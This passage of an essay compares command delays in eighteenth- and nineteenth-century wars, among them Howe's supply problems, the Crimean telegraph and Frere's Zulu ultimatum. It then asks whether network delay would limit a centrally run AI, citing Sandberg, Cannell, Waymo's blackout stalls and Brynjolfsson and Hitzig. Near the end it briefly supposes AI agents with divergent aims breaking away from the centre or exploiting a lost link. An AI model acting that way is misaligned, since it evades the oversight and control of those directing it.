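The army got most of its food from the British Isles. Contractors delivered it to Cork in Ireland, where officials inspected it and loaded it onto ships. In April 1776 one firm agreed to supply 12,000 men for sixteen months at 5¼ pence per daily ration, or about £128,000 excluding shipping. A typical ration was a pound of flour, a pound of beef, and some peas, butter and oatmeal, weighing roughly two and a half pounds.

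A horse ate about twelve times as much as a soldier by weight. Krieger writes that Howe calculated he would need 3,662 horses to move his regiments out of Boston, and 50 tons of hay and oats a day to feed them. In three weeks the horses would have eaten more than the 1,000 tons of food that contractors had agreed to send each month to all the garrisons in North America. The Treasury did not want to ship hay, so generals had to find most of it in America. An army without enough horses could not go far from the sea or a navigable river.

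In *Logistics and the Failure of the British Army in America, 1775-1783* (2015, first published in 1975), Bowler argued that historians had overlooked supply as a major British weakness. The army wanted to keep six months' food in reserve but did so in only 23 of the 79 months between Lexington and Yorktown, according to a review of the book, *logistics and failure of british army* (2022). Krieger says the army usually had no more than thirty days' supply. If Bowler's count is right, this cannot be true of the whole war, but it fits the worst periods. In December 1778 Sir Henry Clinton wrote from New York that he had two weeks' flour and enough meat to last until early February.

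The British army in America received food roughly six months after asking for it. A letter from New York took about a month to reach London. Officials then had to buy the food and collect it at Cork, and the supply voyages took three to four months, according to The National Interest. *Francis Rush Clark's Drawing "A Country Waggon"* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2015) describes a convoy with wagons and horses that left Plymouth on 20 July 1776 and took four months to cross. Instant messages would have saved only the first month, so the army would still have needed about five months' food in reserve.

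Faster messages would have prevented some waste and could have prevented some shortages. In July 1777 the official in charge of food at New York complained that London had sent so many peas that they were rotting in his stores. The king blamed some shortages on commanders who did not make clear how many men they had to feed.

Many other failures had little to do with distance. Contractors delivered some barrels of beef more than 40 pounds short, and inspectors at Cork found live maggots in peas that had not yet left Ireland. The navy forced sailors from the supply ships to join its own crews. *A Book Review* (Researching the American Revolution, 2017), another review of Bowler, describes a whole supply fleet stranded this way while its cargo spoiled. Supplies became adequate late in the war, but by then other problems were limiting operations. Bowler did not think that logistics alone explained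 the defeat.

### Operations that ran out of food

After leaving Boston in March 1776, Howe took his army to Halifax, Nova Scotia. On 7 May he told Germain that he had only thirteen days' meat. He had to wait for supply ships before he could sail for New York, and he landed on Staten Island in early July. If he had had another month or two before winter, he might have taken Philadelphia that year as well as New York and New Jersey.

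Howe had other reasons to wait. He thought he had far too few troops to attack New York. The American invasion of Quebec had drawn off soldiers and artillery, according to Our American Revolution's *The New York Campaign (July to November 1776)*. With more meat in May, he might have reached Staten Island sooner, but he would probably still have waited there for reinforcements.

Food shortages probably did more harm that winter. New York did not have enough provisions for the whole army, so Howe spread part of it across New Jersey to live off the countryside. At Christmas Washington surprised one of these garrisons, at Trenton, and the British gave up much of New Jersey. Black (2017), in *The Geopolitics of the American Revolution*, calls Washington's attack a make-or-break operation because it helped Congress raise a new army for 1777.

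In 1779 Frederick Haldimand, the governor of Quebec, planned to seize Oswego on Lake Ontario to distract the Americans from Clinton's army further south, but he had to abandon the plan for lack of food. Clinton did little that year either. Bowler argued that historians had overemphasized Clinton's caution and that his real difficulty was supply. Clinton often blamed food shortages after the war, when he had a reputation to defend, but his letters from 1778 show that the shortages were real. According to the Museum of the American Revolution's *Read the Revolution*, he spent that summer and autumn foraging around New York to provision the army for its next campaigns.

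### Taking towns and holding them

At one time or another, Britain held every major town in the thirteen colonies. Black notes that about three-quarters of the population of European and African descent lived within 75 miles of the coast, so the navy could land troops near most of the people who mattered politically. O'Shaughnessy, whom Krieger quotes, wrote that Britain had "an army of conquest, but not an army of occupation". It never had enough soldiers to occupy more than part of the country.

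Howe held New York, Philadelphia and Rhode Island when he wrote to Germain on 30 November 1777. He explained that he could form an attacking force if he gave up one of the three, but that the public would then think he was losing (letter printed in Black 2025, *The Strategies and Politics of the American War of Independence*). Clinton later complained that the British kept occupying places and then abandoning them, which left the loyalists there without protection.

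Distance made the army smaller, since each soldier cost more to send and feed. Reinforcements could arrive after the short northern campaigning season had ended. Foraging parties needed escorts, and the skirmishes that followed gave American troops experience. But ministers also limited the war effort for reasons that had little to do with distance. North feared that higher taxes would turn voters against the war, and the government delayed full naval mobilisation until 1778 partly to avoid provoking France and Spain.

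### Whose side was time on?

Robert Dunkerly, one of thirty contributors to the Journal of the American Revolution's *What Strategy Could Either Side Have Used to Win the War* (2018), gives the usual reasons for thinking that time favoured the rebels. The longer they survived, the more legitimate they looked to foreign governments and the more experienced their army became, while the British public would tire of paying for the war.

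This is right about foreign help, but the rebels were also becoming exhausted. By 1780 hyperinflation had wrecked the American economy. In January 1781 the Pennsylvania regiments mutinied over pay, food and clothing, and Congress discharged five-sixths of the men. Britain could still borrow and never had a serious financial crisis during the war. Black concludes from this in a 2017 essay that the side better able to tolerate its own weaknesses was likely to win.

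### Could better generals have won?

Some historians think Britain had almost no chance of winning. Robson, in *The War of American Independence Reconsidered*, describes talented and well-meaning men failing at "an impossible task", but he thought victory very unlikely rather than impossible, since he allows that military geniuses with an imaginative government behind them could have succeeded. John Knight, another contributor, argues that Britain had lost by late 1776 because it could not win a political war on the battlefield.

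Piers Mackesy was more optimistic. His book *The War for America* (1964) looked at the conflict from the position of ministers in London, who had to weigh America against the West Indies, India and the defence of Britain itself. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books that year found his answer to whether the attempt was hopeless "perhaps ambiguous". In a later lecture, *Could the British Have Won the War of Independence?* (1975), he judged the British commanders ineffective but thought that Britain could have persevered. Britain still held New York and Charleston after Yorktown and could have fought on from there, but it would have won only if the Americans had given up first.

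O'Shaughnessy thinks the British commanders were capable, often innovative men whom George III had picked on merit. He believes they failed because they had too few resources and too little loyalist support against a popular revolution. His account makes it harder to argue that better generals would have won. Even so, he believes the outcome remained in doubt until Yorktown.

Black has warned repeatedly against treating Britain's defeat as inevitable. In 2017 he argued that doing so belittles what the rebels achieved and hides the uncertainty people faced when they made their choices. But he finds it unclear whether Britain could still have won after its setbacks in the south between October 1780 and January 1781.

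Black's 2025 article gives more weight to public opinion. Each colony had its own government, militia and supplies, so a British victory in one had limited effect on the others. Black thinks that if Britain had won more battles, the rebels might have turned to guerrilla warfare or adopted the rebel general Charles Lee's plan to confiscate the estates of anyone who refused to join them. On this view, destroying Washington's army might not have ended the war.

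### The same ocean in other wars

Britain had conquered Canada across the same ocean less than twenty years before Saratoga. Under Pitt, however, the colonial assemblies had voted men and money for the army. In 1775 colonial militias overthrew the royal governors, and the British army soon had to fight to collect hay. Black points out that Britain's aim had also changed, because it had taken Canada from France but now wanted its own subjects to become loyal again. The government therefore told Howe and his brother, the admiral, to negotiate as well as fight, and British commanders treated captured rebels leniently.

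The rebels failed when they invaded Canada in 1775, though they had a shorter journey than the British. An officer outside Quebec complained in March 1776 that they had hardly any powder, no trained gunners and no cash to recruit Canadians, few of whom supported the rebels. As soon as the ice on the St Lawrence melted, a British squadron arrived from across the Atlantic and relieved the city. The British had farther to travel, but ships could carry their supplies almost to the city walls. Britain also got ten regiments to India, a much longer voyage, between 1780 and 1782, and kept its main positions there.

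Other revolts partly support the distance argument. Britain put down risings in Scotland in 1715 and 1745 and in Ireland in 1798, whereas Haiti and most of Spanish and Portuguese America later won independence from rulers across the Atlantic. But the Dutch had rebelled successfully against Spain with no ocean between them, and Nova Scotia and Britain's Caribbean islands did not rebel although they were just as far from London as the thirteen colonies. Distance probably helped popular revolts survive, but it did not cause them.

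### What the New York landing showed

General Thomas Gage, Howe's predecessor, told London in 1775 that he needed 32,000 men to restore order. The following summer Britain landed an army on Staten Island that was the largest it had ever sent abroad and the largest any European power had yet sent to the Americas.

Howe's troops beat Washington on Long Island on 27 August 1776. Benjamin Huggins, another of the Journal's contributors, writes that the next day about 9,500 Americans were behind fortifications at Brooklyn with the East River at their backs. Howe began a siege instead of storming the lines, and Washington got his men across the river in fog. About a third of the thirty contributors think Britain's best chance that year was to trap or destroy Washington's army around New York. Others doubt this would have ended the rebellion for good. Robert Fanelli expects the Americans would have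 raised another army or fought a guerrilla war, and Don Hagist thinks the rebellion would have broken out again unless Britain settled the disputes behind it.

The campaign is good evidence that Britain could put a winning army in America despite the distance. By December Washington's force had nearly disintegrated. But Britain could not afford a second effort on that scale, and Germain had thought it essential to end the rebellion in one campaign. Distance therefore made Howe's missed chance at Brooklyn much more damaging. In a war closer to home, the government could have replaced its losses more cheaply and tried again.

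### France enters the war

Britain's position became much worse in 1778, when France joined the Americans. Spain entered the war in 1779, and by the end of 1780 Britain was also fighting the Dutch. The French and Spanish fleets together outnumbered the British, and in 1779 they entered the Channel while a French army waited to invade England. Unlike in the Seven Years' War, Britain had no allies on the European continent to keep French armies busy.

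Germain and Lord Sandwich, who ran the navy, moved forces to the West Indies and ordered Clinton to give up some of his troops. Supply ships now had to get past French warships as well as cross the Atlantic. Syrett (1970), in *Shipping and the American War, 1775-83*, argued that having to support a large army and fleet in the Americas while facing a coalition in Europe fatally compromised Britain's war effort.

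French help did not bring quick success. After France entered the war, Britain kept New York, captured Savannah and Charleston, and faced no further invasion of Canada. Before the alliance the rebels could avoid defeat, but they had no fleet that could cut off a British army on the coast. Black credits the French navy with turning their survival into victory. France also had to direct its fleets across the Atlantic by letter, so slow messages hampered France as well as Britain.

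### What could an answer in a day have changed?

If London, but not Paris or Congress, had been able to exchange messages with its generals in a day, it would probably have made little difference at the start of the war. In November 1774 Gage warned that New England would fight, and he recommended sending 20,000 men. Ministers had time to act on this before the fighting began in April 1775, but they underestimated the rebellion and instead told him to meet force with force.

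At Brooklyn, Washington escaped two nights after the battle, so with much faster communication Germain could just about have ordered an assault in time. But Howe could see the fortifications and had watched his men die attacking similar ones at Bunker Hill. Germain thought nobody understood this kind of war better than Howe, so he probably wouldn't have overruled Howe from London.

The decisions of 1777 are the most likely to have changed with faster communication, because Germain could have intervened that June, when Howe was already behind schedule. Without the victory at Saratoga, the Americans might have waited longer for a French alliance. But France was already sending them weapons and had been rebuilding its navy since the late 1760s, so it might well have joined the war later.

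Daily messages would not have made the government better at coordinating its generals. According to The National Interest, ministers mostly deferred to the commanders in America, and North was not forceful enough to impose a single strategy. Krieger writes that the minister responsible for the army did not attend important cabinet meetings on America. After 1778, faster orders might have hurt Clinton, since London could have taken his troops away sooner.

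Clinton lost a chance in 1780 because he had not told anyone in New York what he planned to do. He meant to return from Charleston, advance into New Jersey and force Washington to fight while the Americans were outnumbered. Before he got back, loyalists persuaded the general in charge in New York, Wilhelm von Knyphausen, to land in New Jersey with a smaller force, which ruined the surprise. If London could have relayed messages between the two men within days, Knyphausen could have asked Clinton before he moved. But Clinton could have avoided the problem by explaining his plan before he sailed south, or by writing from Charleston.

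In 1781 Germain could have settled the dispute between Clinton and Cornwallis over Virginia before the French fleet arrived. He had no warnings to pass on, though, and Krieger criticises Sandwich for failing to keep track of French warships as they left for the West Indies. With enough warning, Clinton might still have got Cornwallis's army away. But Black thinks even withdrawing the army from Yorktown would not have won the war, because the British had already fought to a stalemate in both the middle colonies and the south.

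## What the telegraph changed in distant command

In 1855 generals on campaign began to receive orders from their governments within a day. Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire were at war with Russia and were besieging its naval base at Sevastopol, in the Crimea. The siege had lasted through the winter, and the British public was impatient for news.

### A cable under the Black Sea

Peterson notes in *The Queen's Messenger* that The Times took 20 days to print its correspondent's account of the battle of Balaclava in October 1854. That month the British foreign secretary proposed a quicker route. A steamer would take short messages across the Black Sea to Varna, in what is now Bulgaria, and a courier would carry them on to the nearest Austrian telegraph office. Messages would reach London in five or six days. Lord Raglan, the British commander, agreed to use this route only occasionally.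 He gave no reason, but Peterson suspects that he did not want to lose his independence.

A private firm, R. S. Newall and Co., then offered to lay about 300 miles of cable from Varna to the Crimea. The line opened on 25 April 1855, and the first coded messages took about five hours to reach London and Paris, though later ones often took about a day. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the London evening papers had news on 11 May of a Russian attack made the previous morning.

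If a letter took 20 days each way, a round trip took at least 40 days, compared with about two by telegraph. The French launched a major operation roughly every two weeks in the early summer of 1855, so the telegraph cut the delay ratio from about 3, much the same as Howe's in 1777, to less than 0.2. At that ratio, stale orders should have almost disappeared.

### What London wanted to know

The day after the line opened, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the Commons that he would have the army's commander, Lord Raglan, pressed for news. By 3 May an MP was reminding ministers that they had ordered Raglan to report daily by telegraph, and asking sarcastically whether any report had come and whether anyone could read it (Hansard). Another MP had already urged the government to get more detail from Raglan, whose latest telegram said only that two more Russian divisions had arrived.

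Ministers had good reasons to publish little. Anyone who could compare a coded telegram with its exact text might break the code. The Spectator also pointed out that news from Sevastopol could go by telegraph to London, then to St Petersburg, and help the Russian commander inside the fortress.

Raglan died in June. His successor, General James Simpson, reportedly spent up to 14 hours a day answering telegrams and complained that "the telegraph has upset everything!" Peterson, who takes this from a history written a century later, adds that Simpson had no proper staff to share the work. At least one request was trivial. Palmerston later admitted to the Commons that the war minister, Lord Panmure, had recommended "young Dowbiggin" to Simpson in the middle of a long telegram, if he was fit and there was a vacancy (Hansard). The telegraph shifted to the general some of the overload that had fallen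 on the king under Philip II.

The senior British admiral, Sir Edmund Lyons, reportedly thought the cable had shortened the war by two or three months. Peterson quotes this opinion but gives no example of a decision that the cable improved.

### Napoleon III and his generals

Napoleon III's first attempt to direct the Crimean campaign by telegraph went badly. He wanted his army to defeat the Russian forces outside Sevastopol and surround the city before continuing the siege. On 3 May a French and British force sailed for Kertch, a port on the Russians' main supply route. That night General François Canrobert, the French commander, received a telegram that the emperor had sent the day before, telling him to attack the Russian field army as soon as his reserves arrived. The message, as Hamley summarises it in *The War in the Crimea*, did not mention Kertch. Canrobert still sent a fast steamer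 to recall the French ships, and the whole expedition came back.

Canrobert resigned by telegraph on 16 May, and General Aimable Pélissier replaced him within days, whereas replacing Abercromby in 1758 had taken four months. Canrobert had other troubles besides the telegram. An officer had just brought the emperor's detailed plan from Paris, and the allied commanders could not agree on who would guard the British trenches while the other troops were away. Canrobert's colleagues had also long thought him indecisive.

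Pélissier was much less compliant. He told Paris that he would continue the siege and send the expedition to Kertch after all. Napoleon replied that he did not pretend to command the army from Paris, but argued that sending 14,000 men to Kertch was a mistake. Pélissier sent them anyway. They landed on 24 May, and allied ships destroyed Russian supplies all around the Sea of Azov. Hamley points out that the expedition achieved much of what the emperor wanted by cutting the Russians' main supply line. The telegram to Canrobert had therefore caused a three-week delay in an operation that helped the emperor's own plan.

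In early June Napoleon III sent "a positive order" to surround Sevastopol before going on with the siege. Pélissier had already telegraphed that he would attack the city's outer defences on the 7th. He went ahead, and the French captured them but lost 5,440 men. A week later the emperor repeated his order. Pélissier answered that he could not fully carry it out, and asked for either more freedom or permission to resign. He wrote that he could not command "at the end, sometimes paralysing, of an electric wire".

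On 18 June Pélissier attacked the main defences and failed. The allies lost about 5,000 men that day and in the bombardment the day before. Pélissier had just removed General Pierre Bosquet, who knew the ground well, and had cancelled the final bombardment without consulting Raglan. The historian Alexander Kinglake suggested that the emperor's telegrams had upset Pélissier enough to cloud his judgement. Hamley mentions this theory but says that nobody has quite explained the mistakes. Pélissier and Bosquet had quarrelled partly over a captured plan that Bosquet had failed to pass on, which had nothing to do with the telegraph.

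Napoleon came close to dismissing Pélissier, but the war minister, Marshal Vaillant, sided with the general. In September the French stormed the Malakoff, the key to the defences, and the Russians abandoned the south side of the city. Nobody tried the emperor's plan, so this success does not prove it was wrong. Hamley himself thought it would have brought a quick surrender if it had succeeded.

Pélissier's objections were mostly about things that were hard to judge from Paris. His army would have to march through long, narrow passes against an enemy whose strength and positions he did not know, and it might not be able to retreat. The emperor's information was now only a day old, but much of it came in messages a few sentences long, so he still knew far less than Pélissier.

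### Frere starts a war

In 1878 no telegraph cable reached southern Africa. Sir Bartle Frere, the British High Commissioner there, had the task of uniting the British colonies, the Boer republics (states founded by Dutch-speaking settlers) and the African kingdoms in one confederation. He decided that the Zulu kingdom stood in the way. According to the Herald, the government in London did not want a war with the Zulus because it thought eastern Europe and India were more pressing.

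| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 1878 | Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the colonial secretary, writes to Frere that he hopes to avoid war |
| 10 December | Frere replies that he sees little ground for this hope |
| 11 December | Frere's officials give the Zulus an ultimatum that expires in 30 days and requires them to disband their army |
| 11 January 1879 | British troops invade Zululand |
| About 15 January | Frere's reply of 10 December reaches London |
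| 22 January | A Zulu army destroys a British camp at Isandlwana and kills more than 1,300 of its defenders |
| 23 January | Hicks Beach answers Frere's reply |

Frere's letter took about 36 days to arrive, and by then British troops had been in Zululand for four days. When Hicks Beach answered it, he did not know about the defeat at Isandlwana the day before.

News could travel faster than this if a ship took it to Madeira or to St Vincent in the Cape Verde islands, which both had cables to Europe. In July 1879 Hicks Beach read the Commons a telegram about the final British victory that Frere had dated at Cape Town 15 days earlier (Hansard). If Frere had sent news of the ultimatum at that speed on 11 December, it could have reached London on the 26th. An answer could have reached Cape Town on 10 January, the day before the invasion, but only if ministers decided at once and a ship was waiting.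 The 30-day ultimatum therefore left London almost no time to stop the war. Frere's critics have long suspected that he counted on this.

Frere knew before he acted that London wanted to avoid war. In the October letter, Hicks Beach had hoped to do so through "a spirit of forbearance and reasonable compromise", and Frere quoted these words in his own letter the day before the ultimatum (Hansard). The October letter expressed a hope rather than a prohibition, but according to Fandom's *The Anglo Zulu war*, a wiki article, Hicks Beach wrote in November that "we cannot have a Zulu war" on top of Britain's other troubles. If he sent this to Frere that month and it took 36 days, it would have arrived between 7 December and 5 January, possibly too late for the ultimatum but before the invasion.

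With a cable, Hicks Beach could have ordered Frere to extend the deadline. Frere needed London's troops and would have found a direct order much harder to ignore, so a cable would probably have delayed the war, though it might not have prevented it. Hicks Beach told the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could with one.

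Frere also controlled much of what London knew. In his December letter he wrote that he knew of no information about the Zulus reaching the government "other than what has passed through me". A cable would also have carried his alarming reports faster. It would have helped Hicks Beach more if he had also used it to question people who disagreed with Frere, such as John Colenso, the Bishop of Natal.

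### Does more information help a commander?

The military historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Command in War* (1985) that better communications often fail to make an army easier to command. Commanders never have all the information they want. They can gather more, which takes more reports, more channels and a larger staff, or they can organise the army to need less, by giving each unit a clear task and enough troops and supplies to carry it out alone. Van Creveld thought the second approach had usually worked better, from the Roman legions to the Israeli divisions of 1967.

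Better communications can make the first approach worse. A headquarters that can ask for a detail tends to do so, and someone in the field has to stop and find the answer. The headquarters may then delay its decision until the answer comes. Van Creveld's best-known example is the American army in Vietnam, where commanders of several ranks sometimes circled in helicopters above a single company in a firefight, each able to radio the captain on the ground.

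Van Creveld thought armies should keep using the telegraph. He admired Helmuth von Moltke, who directed Prussia's war against Austria in 1866. Moltke used telegraphs and railways to bring separate armies together, but gave their commanders short, general orders and let them decide the details. Moltke warned that a general could not act boldly with a telegraph wire attached to his back.

The Crimean War supports van Creveld's claim that faster messages make the centre ask for more information, since within about a week of the line opening Raglan was under orders to report daily. The evidence that the telegraph slowed decisions is weaker. Canrobert dropped the Kertch expedition because of a telegram, but he was hesitant by nature, and Pélissier went ahead with it despite using the same telegraph line.

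Van Creveld also chose his own cases, and generals given wide discretion have also failed, as Cornwallis did in Virginia in 1781. Discretion works best when subordinates understand the plan and share its aims, and van Creveld accepted that it depends on training and trust. He also thought a commander should have a "directed telescope", a way to look closely at any part of the army without relying on routine reports. General Adolphe Niel, an engineer who wrote to Paris separately from Pélissier, played a similar role for Napoleon III. But Niel favoured the emperor's plan, so his reports were a poor test of it.

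### Who should start and end a war?

The case for central control is stronger for decisions about whether to go to war than for decisions about how to fight, which are the subject of much of van Creveld's evidence. Only the government in London could weigh a war with the Zulus against the one it had just begun in Afghanistan. Such decisions are rare, so leaving them to the central government adds little to its workload. The Zulus were not about to invade Natal, so Britain would have lost little by waiting another month, whereas a British invasion of Zululand was very hard to undo.

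Central control does not prevent war when the government itself wants one. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* gives the Ems telegram of 1870 a significant role in the outbreak of war between France and Prussia. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, shortened a telegram about the king's talks with the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, then gave it to the press. France declared war six days later.

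Fast messages also help end wars. British and American diplomats signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the news had not crossed the Atlantic by 8 January 1815, when Britain lost about 2,000 men fighting the Americans at New Orleans.

A cable reached Natal in December 1879, and Britain was soon fighting another war nearby, against the Boers of the Transvaal. In February 1881 the government telegraphed General Sir George Colley an offer of talks and told him to give the Boers a reasonable time to answer. Colley gave them 48 hours. He occupied Majuba Hill before their answer reached him, and on 27 February the Boers stormed it and killed him. Colley had still acted hastily, but the telegraph let London stop the war before reinforcements could avenge him. His successor, Sir Evelyn Wood, signed a truce on 6 March and agreed peace terms later that month.

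## Would message delay constrain a centrally run AI?

Suppose one AI system, or a set of identical systems, directed machines and people all over the world from a single data centre. Its orders would travel mostly through optical fibre, which carries signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, or 210,000 kilometres a second. An order would take about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres away. The round trip would take about 0.2 seconds, plus the time the AI took to decide. A four-month round trip for messages between London and New York was about 50 million times as long.

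Several writers have argued that delay could still matter, because a fast enough AI would find 0.2 seconds a very long time.

### How long is a fifth of a second?

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, argued that the faster a system processes information, the longer its internal delays appear from the inside. He divided the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time the system needs for one processing step. A human brain scores about 1, because a signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses its 0.1 metres in a thousandth of a second, and a processing step takes about as long. A system with a higher score completes more steps while waiting for information from its other parts. This score is a kind of delay ratio that measures delay against the decision maker's own speed.

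Cannell developed the argument in an essay from about 2011, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*. He estimated that a machine built like a brain but running on electronic circuits could think a million times faster than a person, and so live through a year every thirty seconds. The table shows the 0.2-second round trip multiplied by several speed-ups.

| Speed compared with a human | How long 0.2 seconds would seem | A similar round trip by letter |
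|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 33 minutes | None |
| 1 million times | 2.3 days | Calais to Bruges and back, 1588 |
| 50 million times | Nearly 4 months | New York to London and back, 1770s |
| 1 billion times | 6 years | Longer than Manila to Madrid and back |

Cannell compared a million-fold speedup to the era before the telegraph. At a billion-fold, he thought a single power ruling the world would be "unlikely or impossible", as would global governments and modern markets. Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, calculated how far apart minds could be and still converse. If they could tolerate a delay that felt to them like two seconds, minds running a million times faster than ours would have to live within 300 metres of one another.

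Cannell and Henson were writing about hypothetical minds, and nobody has built an AI that does everything a million times faster than a person. Such an AI would not have to sit idle while it waited. One reader of Cannell's essay replied that an electronic mind could slow itself down when it had nothing to do, and a reader of Henson's suggested that it could manage a thousand times as many projects at once.

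### Orders go stale at the pace of events

The more serious objection is that thinking faster does not make an AI's orders go out of date any sooner. A lorry travelling at 90 kilometres an hour moves 5 metres in 0.2 seconds, however fast the AI directing it can think. An army marching 20 kilometres a day moves about 5 centimetres in that time. If the AI experiences those 0.2 seconds as two days, it can spend them preparing for whatever the next report might contain.

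Fast thinking also shortens the round trip, because the centre decides sooner. Current AI systems can spend minutes reasoning about a hard problem. If one takes a minute over a decision, the network accounts for only 0.2 seconds of the 60.2-second round trip. Philip II's court likewise caused most of the delay in his reply to Margaret of Parma in 1565. A faster AI would therefore send orders based on more recent information, even though it could do more thinking during the network delay.

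In the delegation model at the start of this report, a centre with a four-month round trip for messages should let an agent decide as long as the agent's bias is below 20 units. With a 0.2-second round trip, the limit falls to about 0.003, so even a slight difference in aims is a reason for the centre to keep the decision. The limit grows with the square root of the speed of events, so if events also moved a million times faster, it would be a thousand times larger, or about 3. Events would have to move about 50 million times faster to bring the limit back to 20.

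In a 2018 paper, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg made the same point about any controller that tracks a changing quantity, such as a thermostat. A faster controller tracks it better, but if the controller and the quantity speed up together, "nothing changes". He also thought the case for decentralising would be stronger if local computers sped up but communication did not. Local agents who thought as fast as the centre could do a great deal in 0.2 seconds, including breaking away from it.

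### People and machines as opponents

A delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters against human opponents. A person takes about that long to react to a signal, and a government or army staff takes hours or days to change a plan. If Germain had commanded with that delay in 1777, his delay ratio for Howe's changes of plan would have been less than one ten-millionth, compared with about 3 by letter.

Against other machines, the delay can be far too long. The times for the first three cases below come from Sandberg.

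| Situation | Time available | Delay ratio with a 0.2-second round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automated share trading | 10 milliseconds | 20 |
| Firing an airbag after a crash begins | 15 to 30 milliseconds | 7 to 13 |
| Missile flight between Islamabad and Delhi | 5 minutes | 0.0007 |
| The Armada's stay off Calais | 32 hours | 0.000002 |

Trading firms deal with message delay by placing their computers close to the exchange and letting them trade without waiting for approval. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A situation can also change too fast for a distant centre when no other machine is competing, as in a car crash, so carmakers put the airbag controller in the car.

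A war between two AIs might be slower than share trading. Sandberg notes that large machines respond slowly to commands, and that very fast sensors receive too little light or sound in each instant to give a clear picture. Within 0.1 seconds, a central AI could order a ship to turn, but the ship would take minutes to do it. Cyberattacks and defence against missiles or drones leave much less time, so the AI would probably have to give its local systems discretion in those cases. A rival that ran its own forces from another continent would have the same problem, as France did in Canada.

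Reinforcements take time to arrive even when orders are almost instant. Sandberg writes that an empire cannot hold together if a rebellious province can entrench itself before troops arrive from the capital. An AI that learned of a revolt within 0.1 seconds of its start might still need days to get machines there, unless it already had some nearby.

### When the link fails

These calculations assume that the link works. An enemy can jam a radio signal or cut a cable, just as American privateers captured the packet ships carrying British mail. In the delegation model, a week without contact raises the tolerable bias from 0.003 to almost 5. An agent whose aims differed from the centre's by one unit would then be well worth trusting with decisions, although the centre would do better to overrule it on a normal day.

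The centre therefore has to decide in advance what its agents may do if they lose contact. Burgoyne's case shows the risk of leaving this unclear. An agent with no authority to act alone may stop, or keep following orders that no longer make sense. But if the centre gives its agents broad emergency powers, it has to trust them not to use those powers at other times, and an agent with its own aims might even benefit if the link failed.

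Distance would also matter again in space. A message to Mars and its answer would take roughly 9 to 42 minutes. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the round trip as 4.3 to 21 minutes, but these figures match the one-way time. A rover about to slide down a slope cannot wait that long for an answer. For slower decisions, Mars would still be easier to govern from Earth than New York was from London. Even at 42 minutes, the model's limit is only about 0.3.

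### Fifteen hundred stalled cars

Overload is harder to dismiss, because it has already stopped a fleet of autonomous machines. Waymo's driverless taxis share the same software, make most decisions themselves and sometimes request help from a remote operator. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many did so at once that a backlog built up and some waited in the road for an answer. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars in person at least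 63 times. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

The requests could reach the operators in a fraction of a second, so faster messages would not have helped. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the problem an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' own software had failed.

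In an invented example, 1,500 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so 12 or 13 constantly busy operators can keep up. If a blackout makes every car send a question every two minutes, the company needs 375 operators. Identical agents make such surges more likely, because the same situation makes them all need help.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars would then need to send fewer requests, much as van Creveld advised for armies. According to a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, and clearing them might require moving particular cars first. That would be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent, because it requires coordinating the cars with one another.

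The Waymo case is weaker evidence about a centre run entirely by AI, because people answered the cars' questions. An AI could answer many more at once than people could. It would still need enough computing power for the busiest day, and most of that power would go unused on an ordinary day.

### The case for letting headquarters decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to reduce overload enough to make central control attractive in much of the economy. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning could not work well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that Hayek was also concerned with reaction time, since conditions change while a planner collects the facts.

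Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can codify local knowledge, turning what a shopkeeper knows about his customers into data that headquarters can copy. It can also process far more information than a human planner. A large retailer's head office, with sales data from every shop, may already know more about demand than the shopkeeper does.

Their model compares a chain whose headquarters owns two cafés with one where each manager owns his own. Ownership matters because it strengthens a person's hand when they divide the profits, which gives him more reason to put in effort. Two numbers decide the result:

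- λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together.
- α is the share of his effort's value that a manager could produce in his own café without headquarters.

Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Headquarters always has more incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make his effort more than 1.6 times as valuable for this condition to hold.

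This result holds only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. Otherwise, local ownership is always better in the model, because the cafés are worthless to headquarters without the people who know how to run them.

The model also has a version of overload. With *N* cafés and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

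With 100 cafés and the same α of 0.2, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, λ only has to be above 1.2.

The paper's best evidence predates modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also show that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because a large company can still leave many decisions to its branches.

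### What the model leaves out

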